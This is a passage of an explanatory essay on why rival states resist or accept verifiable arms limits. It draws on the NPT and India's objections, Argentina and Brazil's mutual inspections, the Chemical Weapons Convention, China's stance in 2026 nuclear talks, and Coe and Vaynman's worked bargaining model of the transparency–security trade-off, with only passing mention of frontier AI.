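# When adversarial states accept verifiable limits on arms and on frontier AI

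## What verifiable limits are and why rivals resist them

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to restrict the weapons they build, test or deploy. A limit is verifiable if the other side can check compliance well enough to act on what it finds. Governments have negotiated such limits on nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and conventional armies, and some people now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Rivals seldom agree to verifiable limits, and the agreements they do reach may not last. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia has expired with nothing in its place.

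This reluctance looks odd because arming is so expensive. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Much of this spending cancels out. If two rivals each buy a hundred missiles, neither gains much on the other, and they could have had roughly the same balance by agreeing to buy none. Political scientists have long asked a similar question about war, which is why states fight when a bargain could spare them the destruction. But wars are uncommon, whereas nearly every state arms nearly all the time.

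Most arming has gone on outside any agreed limit, and this needs explaining, even if one can quibble with calling such limits rare. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined over four decades. Some of these, though, cover places such as Antarctica and the seabed, where the parties had little to give up.

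### Cooperation between potential enemies

In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation ..." that make war less likely, reduce its scope and violence if it comes, and lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Egel and Vaynman (2021) complain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that analysts readily quote this definition but then fail to apply it.

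People often overlook that arms control need not mean fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, depending on which made a surprise attack less tempting. A missile that can survive an enemy's first strike gives its owner less reason to fire early, so both sides may be safer if both have such missiles.

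The definition does not require friendship either. Schelling thought rivals could share an interest in avoiding war without trusting each other, and that pretending to trust each other might even keep them from seeing that interest. In his view, the main sanction behind any agreement was the expectation that each side would abstain only if the other did. He saw that sanction at work in the nuclear testing moratorium of his day, which nobody had signed. But he admitted that without inspection rights, neither side could be sure the other was keeping to the moratorium.

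### What verification has to achieve

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into five parts. The treaty's text defines what each side may and may not do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts use the data to assess the other side's forces. Political leaders then judge whether that assessment shows a violation and, if they think it does, decide how to respond. Specialists use "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the judgment, which the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places at the political level. Data alone rarely settle whether a violation has occurred, because treaty language has gaps and satellite images are often ambiguous.

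No treaty is perfectly verifiable. The United States has judged treaties by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Suppose a treaty caps each side at 1,000 missiles. Ten hidden missiles would change little, but three hundred might tempt the cheating state to threaten war. If that state needs three years to build three hundred in secret, and the other side would notice within one year and could match them in another, the treaty passes this test even if the ten are never found.

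Breakout is a secret or sudden move beyond an agreed limit, made to gain an advantage before others respond. The response window is the time a state has to detect a breakout and answer it before the advantage becomes decisive (three years in the invented case). Much of the argument over verification is about the length of that window.

Governments have disagreed about how much verification to demand. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could catch militarily significant violations in time. Officials under Ronald Reagan wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch trivial violations, because they thought Washington would be hurt politically if Moscow appeared to break treaties at will. The Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards looked much alike when officials defended actual treaties before the Senate.

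Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government from cheating unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. As Roberts recounts, Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. The injured state can restore the forces it would have had without the treaty, which leaves the cheat no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé described the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Or the injured state can build up further, until the cheat regrets the violation. The second response deters better, but it costs the injured state money and risks a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted that governments would often be willing to choose it.

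The means of checking differ a good deal in what they ask of the state under observation. National technical means are the monitoring that a state does on its own, mainly by satellite and interception, without the other side's help. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, because they want the intelligence anyway. A treaty can make them work better by forbidding concealment. On-site inspection, by contrast, puts foreign or international inspectors inside the inspected state's territory, and it exists only because that state has agreed to it. Mayhew and colleagues describe several forms:

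- short-notice visits to declared sites, to compare what is there with the data the state has handed over;
- planned visits to watch the destruction of weapons;
- permanent posts at the gates of missile factories;
- challenge inspections at places where there should be nothing to find.

Coe and Vaynman call an agreement a closed deal if each side checks it only through its own intelligence, and an open deal if the limited side also grants access or information. The choice between the two depends partly on what the treaty limits, because satellite images can be used to count silos and ships but cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. It also depends on which country is checking, since many lack powerful monitoring systems of their own and must rely on international organisations.

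### A promise with no court behind it

If a firm breaks a contract, a judge can rule against it and call on the police to enforce the ruling. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the premise that no authority can both make and enforce law between states. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, since several treaties refer cases of non-compliance to it. But it can act only if the major powers agree, and Roberts notes that states tend to lose interest in violations that threaten somebody else's region. Even if there were a good international court, leaders could not bind their successors, so a sincere promise today would be weak evidence of what a different government will want in ten years.

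Under these conditions states look after their own safety, but many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make other states less secure. This is called the security dilemma. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also blockade its neighbours, whatever the country intends.

Jervis uses two games to show why frightened states find it hard to stop arming. In the Stag Hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can spoil the hunt by running off after a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other. The table shows how one state ranks the four possible outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

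| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states show restraint | 1 | 2 |
| It arms while the rival shows restraint | 2 | 1 |
| Both states arm | 3 | 3 |
| It shows restraint while the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

The games differ in whether the state is greedy. In the Stag Hunt it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it may still arm because it suspects that the rival will misjudge the situation or has doubts of its own. In both games the worst outcome for a state is to show restraint while its rival arms, and Jervis thinks fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive such a betrayal is therefore easier to reassure, because it can wait to see what the rival does. Having more time to respond makes cooperation easier even when neither side's intentions have changed.

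Jervis saw two further ways to ease the dilemma. States can split one large exchange into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. They can also inspect each other, which relieves immediate worries and gives warning of coming danger, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later. He also warned that some states do mean harm, and that it is a mistake to treat an aggressor as a frightened defender.

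### What a state may fear from a limit

Coe and Vaynman accept that states fear secret cheating by rivals but deny that this fear can explain why agreements are so rare. Tanks and missile factories are easier to verify than a government's resolve, so a state that wants to show it is keeping a limit can let inspectors in. If it could do that at no risk to itself, inspections would resolve the fear of cheating, and rivals would use them far more often than they do.

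Inspections can expose military secrets unrelated to the banned weapon. An inspector who comes to confirm that an air base holds no banned missiles also learns the layout of the base, the condition of the aircraft and perhaps the habits of the guards. Some inspectors may be spies, who can recruit sources, help to organise a coup or collect targets for a later strike. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that reveals compliance may also reveal facts useful for attacking the inspected state. They set it out in a formal bargaining model and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control. If they are right, a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks, because a state that complies may still have other secrets to protect. The trade-off also depends partly on perception. Egel and Vaynman stress that a government can change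 its view of what it must keep secret and how much it needs to see.

A state may also fear what its rival will do after it has complied. A government that scraps a weapon gives up some of its power to deter attack, and the rival could then observe every clause of the arms treaty and still invade, pay for an uprising or make new demands. For a weak state facing a strong one, this may put its survival at risk. The fear overlaps with the fear of exposure where inspectors themselves help prepare a coup, but better inspection rules cannot remove it, because it concerns what the rival will choose to do years later. The rival's leader can also withdraw a promise of restraint quickly, while rebuilding a dismantled weapons programme may take years.

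A fourth complaint is that the rules are unfair because strong states wrote them to benefit themselves. Some American scholarship on arms control supports this. John Maurer's essay *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three purposes that states pursue, beside disarmament and stability (the prevention of situations in which striking first pays). A state seeking advantage can propose stricter limits for its adversary than for itself, or a limit that looks equal but falls on a technology the adversary needs more. Such limits may prevent wars if some governments are more warlike than others and the limits keep arms from them, but someone has to decide which governments those are. Egel and Vaynman, advising Washington, list as a merit of multilateral agreements that they may "lock in favorable conditions" for the United States, which is close to the critics' complaint.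 Still, a rule can favour the state that wrote it and leave every state better off than an arms race would. Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once.

Removing all four objections might not be enough. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must want a deal before anyone can work out how to inspect without exposing secrets, and that the leaders of today's great powers have not seen the consequences of going without one as serious enough. Each side also wants the best terms it can get and worries that looking eager will lead the other to demand more. This argument is in tension with Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on the trade-off, because even a perfectly safe inspection system is of little use to governments that don't want limits.

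People disagree about what persuades a reluctant government to accept verifiable limits. Advocates of equal terms think states accept limits that also bind the powerful. Those who favour safe inspection would design the checks to reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. Others emphasise believable promises that a state will not suffer for complying. Advocates of pressure argue that governments give way when refusing would hurt them more than agreeing. Sceptics reply that rivals can agree on arms control only when they do not need it. Some look to political change at home, because a new leadership may decide that the old secrets no longer need protecting.

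## The case for equal terms

Critics who call arms control a tool of the powerful usually have the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in mind. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire one and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, these members get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has been in force since 1970. The Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) recounts that the treaty's members renewed it indefinitely in 1995. Diplomats from 187 countries met to review it in 2000.

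People who favour equal terms think states are more likely to refuse a rule that gives members different duties. We can check this roughly against the record. If they are right, refusals should be common under such rules and less common where the duties are the same.

### India's complaint

India put the complaint most forcefully. It carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh (1998), then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended them to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

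Singh's main argument is about consistency. Western governments keep nuclear weapons because they think the weapons deter attack. If they are right, he asked, why would the same weapons not deter attacks on India? And if the weapons make the five safer, why call them dangerous in Indian hands? He thought countries would be treated alike only if everyone disarmed or if every country had an equal claim to security. He could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots".

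He thought the protection that other countries enjoyed made matters worse. Japan, South Korea and Australia had no nuclear weapons, but America's protected them. By his count, only Africa and southern Asia had no nuclear protection, and he called the result "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". Japan and India would make the same promise if both joined the treaty, but India lay between two nuclear-armed neighbours and had no ally's weapons to protect it, as Japan did.

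In Singh's account, India developed nuclear weapons reluctantly. Its government called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965. But China attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later, and Indian leaders sought outside security guarantees but got none. They declined to sign the NPT in 1968, tested a device in 1974 and then did not test again for 24 years.

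Singh blamed two events in the 1990s for ending that restraint. The NPT had been set to run for 25 years, so its indefinite extension in 1995 made a temporary inequality permanent. The next year, negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty with a clause that kept it from taking effect until 44 countries, including India, had joined. Singh regarded the clause as coercion. He said China had insisted on it, which especially galled him because he accused China of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme.

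Singh complained that the rules differ between states and that India faced nuclear-armed rivals with nobody to protect it. A treaty with the same duties for everyone would remove the first grievance, but it would remove the second only if China and Pakistan actually disarmed. Singh did not separate the two, and it is hard to tell from his essay whether either alone would have led India to test.

### Whose interests the treaty serves

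Scholars largely accept that the major powers built the non-proliferation regime to serve their own interests. They disagree about what those interests were and whether the regime leaves other states worse off.

There are two long-standing rival accounts of the NPT. One describes a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb agreed not to build it in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, and the other describes a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed discriminatory rules on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman used a game-theoretic model to argue that the bargain and the coercion depend on each other. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than build a bomb and watch their neighbours do the same, so they will abstain willingly if they expect others to. A few states, however, want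 the bomb regardless of what others do, and unless they are stopped, their neighbours lose the reason to hold back. The superpowers therefore have to coerce these few, which they can manage only because most states don't need to be coerced.

In a roundtable on American policy (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe again offered an explanation for why two enemies would agree to keep the bomb from their own friends. If Washington lets its allies have nuclear weapons, Moscow will let its own allies have them too. Neither superpower then gains much on the other, and both lose influence over allies that can now defend themselves. President Kennedy, for example, feared that Israel's reactor might prompt Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a weapon. By the time the superpowers agreed on the NPT in the late 1960s, Washington had already dealt with a difficult nuclear-armed ally in France, and Moscow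 had dealt with one in China.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and the data supported the theory's predictions. They use the word "collusion" because the United States and the Soviet Union reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of some other states.

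The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts part of this story. Reviewing the paper in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that Moscow cared mainly about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". The Soviet government chose not to criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, since West Germany had already ratified the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. American policy was similarly flexible. President Carter's defence secretary said openly that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the objection aside for the time being.

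If Nuti is right, India's complaint gets stronger, because the rules were unequal on paper and the superpowers also enforced them unevenly, depending on what else they wanted at the time. *A subtle call to greatness* makes a related argument about the treaty's 1995 extension. During the Cold War, a state outside the treaty could sometimes use the superpowers' rivalry to escape pressure. This became harder after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States could entrench "a regime that was widely considered unjust".

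The have-nots may still have been better off for joining. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and most governments seem to want that. A country can get worse terms than the United States and still prefer the treaty to having neighbours that all have the bomb. Nearly all the countries the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons did join. Among the states then thought to have them, Singh names only India, Israel and Pakistan as staying out. Unequal terms do not generally stop states from accepting limits, but they may still matter for the few states that could build a bomb and have some reason to. Those are the states whose membership matters most.

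### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are closer to a test case, because they rejected the NPT and then accepted inspection on different terms. Both considered the treaty discriminatory, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), and each mistrusted the other's nuclear programme. In the mid-1980s their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, decided that the countries should be more open with each other.

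The formal steps came quickly after that. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, sets out the sequence:

- In November 1990 the two governments declared a common nuclear policy, created a shared system of accounting for nuclear material and began inspecting each other.
- In July 1991 they signed an accord in Guadalajara, Mexico, in which both gave up testing, making or acquiring any nuclear explosive device. The accord also set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
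- In December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that amounted to full international safeguards on both programmes.

The third step is surprising because both countries had rejected the NPT, which requires full safeguards of its non-nuclear members. Within five months of the accord, they had agreed to much the same inspections they would have faced under that treaty.

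ABACC covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, according to its *Our Work*. As in a stock audit, a plant keeps records of the material it holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors visit to compare the records with what is there. If uranium is missing, the cause might be a clerical error or diversion to a weapon.

Unusually, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's plants. Brazilian inspectors made 58 visits in 2009 and Argentine inspectors made 60, according to the news agency IPS. The two countries also split the jobs evenly. *ABACC and the Safeguards Regional System* (2019), a talk on the agency's work, describes a governing commission of two Brazilians and two Argentines, with one official from each country in every technical area. Each country supplies about fifty inspectors, who are not permanent staff. The IAEA has its own role under the four-party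 agreement, so other governments need not rely on the two neighbours vouching for each other.

Argentina then joined the NPT in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998. Supporters of equal terms can argue that the mutual arrangement made this possible. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* similarly says that the bilateral commitment enabled the IAEA agreement. But the NPT was as unequal in 1998 as in 1968, and it was now permanent, so if its inequality had been what kept Brazil out, Brazil should not have joined.

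Western pressure on the remaining hold-outs had also grown after the Cold War. Costa's dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy describes the 1990s as a period in which both wanted credibility abroad and closer commercial ties, and joining the NPT helped with credibility. But both governments turned down the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor still lists Argentina as not having one.

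Argentina and Brazil were also an easy case, because their rivalry never grew into an arms race (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s on a national bomb: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Equal terms did get inspectors into plants where the NPT had failed to get them. But Argentina and Brazil each had little to lose if the other cheated, while India had more to lose if China or Pakistan did.

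### A treaty with the same duties for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all its members, unlike the NPT, which gives five members a privileged status. Every member must declare its chemical weapons, destroy them and admit international inspectors. Any member can also demand an inspection at short notice on another member's territory. The United States and Russia had by far the most weapons to destroy. Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

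More than 190 states have joined. Israel signed the convention but has not ratified it, while Egypt and North Korea never signed.

The number of members proves little, because nearly every state joined the unequal NPT as well. India and Pakistan are better evidence, because they refused the NPT but joined the convention, as the equal-terms view predicts. Singh presents India's early membership of the convention as part of its commitment to "comprehensive, universal, and nondiscriminatory approaches" to disarmament. Membership also required a real concession from India, which had earlier denied having chemical weapons but declared a stockpile after joining and then destroyed it under inspection.

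But the two treaties also differ in what states must give up. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by a much stronger country, and few generals think that chemical weapons can. A government might reject the NPT and accept the convention simply because the convention requires a smaller sacrifice. Some states stayed out of the convention, which also suggests that equal duties are not enough on their own. Egypt has long tied its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. The two would have identical duties under the convention, but Egypt would be giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, so the terms may look unequal to a government that counts both.

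### China, inside and outside the privileged group

For most of the NPT's first two decades, China denounced it in language close to India's. China joined in 1992 as one of the five states that may keep their weapons. Its accession is poor evidence about equal terms because China took on few of the duties it had objected to.

China had to concede more under the test ban. The treaty, which China signed in 1996, forbids nuclear explosions by all members. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban left the Americans with far more data. During the negotiations, Chinese diplomats resisted letting states use national technical means to justify demands for on-site inspection. American satellites and sensors were much better than anyone else's, so the diplomats could argue that an equal right to monitor would unfairly give the United States more information.

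In 1996, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether this change in Chinese policy reflected learning or adaptation. A government learns when it changes its mind about what makes it safe, and adapts when it keeps its aims but adjusts its behaviour to new pressures, such as the embarrassment of being the last major power still testing. Johnston thought adaptation explained more of the record. If he was right, one should not expect Chinese cooperation to survive a change in those pressures. A government that is adapting also has good reason to talk about fairness, whether or not fairness motivates it.

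The United States and China publicly disagree about whether China should join nuclear arms control talks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants its replacement to include China. TRT World reports that at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that month, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, complained that the old treaty had ignored a Chinese build-up that was "unprecedented, deliberate, rapid and opaque". China's ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that his country's arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest ones, and that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks.

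Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that China has an estimated 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Shen was talking about the size of China's arsenal and Yeaw about its growth, so both can be right. An arsenal one-eighth the size of a rival's can still alarm that rival if nobody knows how large it will grow.

Equal terms have no obvious meaning between countries whose arsenals differ this much in size. The table applies three simple rules to rounded stockpiles of 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and 600 for China. The rules are illustrations, and no government has proposed them in this form.

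| Rule for all three | United States and Russia, each | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | Keep 5,000 | Keep 600 |
| Cut by half | Keep 2,500 | Keep 300 |
| Stay under 1,000 | Scrap at least 4,000 | May add up to 400 |

All three rules treat the countries alike in some sense, but only the last lets China reach parity, and it requires the United States and Russia to do all the dismantling. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball recommends something like the first rule for all five NPT nuclear powers, to create a better climate for negotiating cuts. A freeze would address Yeaw's worry about growth, but Chinese leaders could see it as agreeing to an eight-to-one disadvantage unless large American and Russian cuts soon followed.

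China's stated position, as Kang describes it in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, is that Washington and Moscow should substantially reduce their stockpiles before they ask China to accept limits. American officials have been flexible about who takes part in talks, but changing the participants does not change the ratio between the stockpiles. In February one official called talks among all five NPT nuclear powers "the next logical, natural step", while leaving two-way talks open.

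Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their joint declaration pledged dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. Kimball was unimpressed, because the five nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. After the summit, Washington was still not negotiating with Moscow or Beijing in any format.

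### Whether the fairness complaint is sincere

Fairness is a convenient complaint for a government that wants more weapons for its own reasons. Admitting those reasons would gain it little, whereas complaining about double standards wins sympathy from every other country with poor terms. Xi called at Shenzhen for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, which commits China to very little while no country is about to destroy its own.

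India's rejection of the test ban is the best evidence for the sceptics. The ban would have bound every country equally, and India had been the first to call for an end to testing. Singh replied that the nuclear powers had carried out over 2,000 tests before they proposed to stop. This is a serious objection, since an equal rule can protect the lead of whoever finished first. But he also acknowledges that India gave national security as one of its reasons for staying out. An Indian interviewee in Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* said more bluntly that "we had no intention of going along with CTBT" (the test ban treaty).

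Observers of the 1998 tests also found other motives. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the tests to a consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to the public's strong desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that India was militarily safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and dismissed talk of nuclear apartheid as an excuse made by the bomb's apologists. These accounts disagree about whether India needed the bomb, but both attribute the decision to something other than the treaty's terms.

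After India's tests, Singh said the country would observe a moratorium on further testing and would negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, provided the ban was universal, non-discriminatory and properly verified. A sceptic will answer that India could easily accept these limits once it had what it wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same, pushing the NPT forward only after they had built arsenals of their own.

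In 1982 China proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear powers would join in. Washington and Moscow have since cut by much more than half, but China still says they must go first. Chinese officials can fairly reply that neither country ever stopped improving its weapons. Still, China's condition is hard to meet and easy for China to change, because nobody can state it as a number.

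When a state rejects limits or inspection as unequal, offering it equal terms tests whether that objection is sincere. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection once it was mutual, which is some evidence that they were sincere, although they had other reasons to agree. India accepted equal terms on chemical weapons but refused them on nuclear tests, so its objection looks partly sincere at best. China's position on warhead numbers has not been tested this way, because nobody has offered it the same ceiling as the United States and Russia.

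The United States and Russia could offer China equal terms without taking much of a risk. They could announce a common ceiling on warheads, with inspections in all three countries, that would take effect only if China accepted it too. Neither would have to scrap any warheads before China answered. But both would have to be willing to go through with the deal, and neither has shown any sign of that.

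A Chinese refusal would show that equal terms were not enough, but it would not prove that Beijing had been lying about fairness. China might accept the ceiling but object to the inspectors. A country with a few hundred warheads relies partly on its enemies not knowing where they are, and inspectors who came to count them would learn their locations.

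## The case for inspections that do not expose the inspected state

A government that refuses inspectors because of what they might learn could accept inspections that revealed less. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model describes how closely one state must monitor another for a limit to hold, and how much this monitoring can reveal before a deal becomes impossible.

### Who arms and who watches

In the model, two states divide a prize, such as a disputed province. One state, the armer, might build a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, wants to stop it. In each period the monitor can start a conflict, which ends the game, or offer the armer a share of the prize. The armer chooses whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. Rejecting the offer also leads to conflict. If the armer accepts, it decides in secret whether to pay for an attempt at arming. If the attempt fails,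 it can pay to try again in the next period. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out at once, because a state with a new weapon wants others to know and offer better terms.

"Conflict" here could mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, a sponsored coup or an arms race. All of these are costly, and the monitor uses them to keep its advantage over the armer.

At the start of each new period, the monitor receives a signal about whether the armer has tried to arm. The signal can miss an attempt, but it never gives a false alarm. If the armer has kept inspectors out, the signal comes only from the monitor's own satellites, spies and intercepts, and is more likely to miss an attempt. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their main results, although deals would be harder to keep because the monitor would sometimes punish an innocent state.

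In Coe and Vaynman's model, an armer without a deal tries to arm whenever it can and keeps inspectors out. They explain in their appendix that the armer refuses inspections because what inspectors saw would help the monitor in a conflict. It is not hiding the attempt to arm, which the monitor already knows about.

In a deal, the armer stops trying to arm, and the monitor gives it a larger share than it would otherwise get. Both can gain because they save the cost of arming and fighting. If the monitor catches the armer cheating, the armer loses the larger share and both act as they would have without a deal.

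### How closely the monitor must watch

The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration.

- A benefit in the next period counts for 0.9 of the same benefit now. If the prize is worth 1 in each period, the whole stream is worth 10.
- Each secret attempt at arming costs 0.05 and has a 0.2 chance of success.
- Once armed, the armer can expect 8 of the 10.
- If conflict comes before then, the monitor can expect 5.5 and the armer 3. Conflict therefore destroys 1.5.

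With these numbers, the monitor would rather start a conflict than let the armer keep trying. Repeated attempts are worth about 4.96 to the armer, even if it gets no share of the prize in the meantime, and the monitor can get 5.5 by fighting. These add up to 10.46, but the attempts use up resources, leaving only about 9.82. So without a deal, or if one collapses, the monitor gets 5.5 and the armer gets 3.

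In a closed deal, the monitor relies on its own intelligence. The deal saves the 1.5 that conflict would destroy, and the monitor can offer the armer up to that amount as a reward for restraint. An attempt to cheat has a 0.2 chance of raising the armer from 3 to 8 in the next period, so the temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.05 = 0.85.

A cheat loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. Let d be the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt. The armer complies if

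0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × d) × 1.5 ≥ 0.85

This requires d to be at least about 0.54, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. A monitor can make a closed deal if its satellites and spies catch six attempts in ten, but not if they catch only four.

Monitoring must be stricter when a state could build the weapon quickly or when the weapon would greatly change the military balance. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred warheads, because a few hidden warheads matter more to a rival that has none. Some weapons are also easier to monitor than others. Warships are large and look nothing like merchant ships, while cyber weapons are hard to detect and hard to tell from civilian software.

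### How much the inspectors may learn

Suppose the monitor's own intelligence catches only four attempts in ten. The armer can make up the difference by admitting inspectors, which makes the deal an open one. If the inspectors learn only whether the armer is arming, there is no transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is then always possible, however tempting the weapon. In the example, raising the value of being armed from 8 to almost 10 raises the required chance of detection from 0.54 to about 0.87, which is high but still short of certainty.

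If monitoring is perfect, a deal leaves neither side weaker, even when one of them can arm so fast that it seems too dangerous to make a deal with. A state that cheats arms no faster than it would have without the deal, and the other state reacts no more slowly. Both save money while the deal lasts.

The proof assumes that periods are short enough that a state can do little arming before the monitor can react. If the armer in the example had a one-in-three chance of success per period, even certain detection would not support a deal, because the armer would too often have the weapon before the monitor could act. Safe inspection therefore cannot sustain a limit on something a state could build within a single period.

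Suppose the inspectors also learn things that would help the monitor in a conflict. The monitor will then keep the deal only if the deal gives it at least as much as attacking with that knowledge would. The armer could expel the inspectors and then arm, so the deal must also give the armer at least as much as it would get by doing that.

The prize is worth 10 in total, of which 1 belongs to the current period and 9 to later ones. If the armer expels the inspectors and then arms, it can expect 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) − 0.05 = 3.55 from then on. Subtracting this from 9 leaves 5.45 for the monitor, or about 6.06 when valued from the next period, the earliest it could attack with what the inspectors had learned. If access raises the monitor's conflict value above 6.06, no division of the prize will satisfy both sides. This limit on what access may reveal is the security requirement. The monitor's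 conflict value was 5.5 before the inspectors arrived, so an increase of about a tenth is enough to make the deal impossible.

Access also makes the transparency requirement harder to meet, because a monitor that would do better in a conflict has less to offer as a reward. The table is based on the assumption that the armer loses whatever the monitor gains from access.

| Monitor's conflict value | Armer's conflict value | Detection needed per period |
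|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 5.75 | 2.75 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 6.25 | 2.25 | No deal possible |

Coe and Vaynman also analyze a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other. The results are much the same, but both states have secrets to protect, and a severe trade-off for either one rules out a deal.

### What makes access dangerous

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on what the treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they work slowly. Building a weapon from existing material is quick, and a state could do it at any military base and pass off the tests as work on ordinary explosives. To verify a ban on building weapons with equal confidence, inspectors would have to visit far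 more places, many of them full of unrelated secrets.

How much of a threat inspectors pose also depends on the country. They are a greater threat where the military runs the factories and the government hides how corrupt or divided it is than where civilian firms own the sites and newspapers already report on the army and the economy.

States can reduce the trade-off by choosing what inspectors see. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases, including some where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw the omission as a flaw, but Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases might have given the United States a list of targets, which Iran would have refused to provide. Instruments can also limit what inspectors learn. In 1987, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a sensor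 to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. War on the Rocks has applied the same reasoning to checks on AI.

A neutral body could also carry out the inspections and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but the monitor must trust the body to report violations, and the inspected state must trust that no spies have joined it.

### Battleships, but not armies or aircraft

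Coe and Vaynman test their model on arms talks between the world wars, several Cold War negotiations and Iraq after 1991. They chose these cases for variety rather than by sampling, so the cases can show that the trade-off has blocked agreements but not how often.

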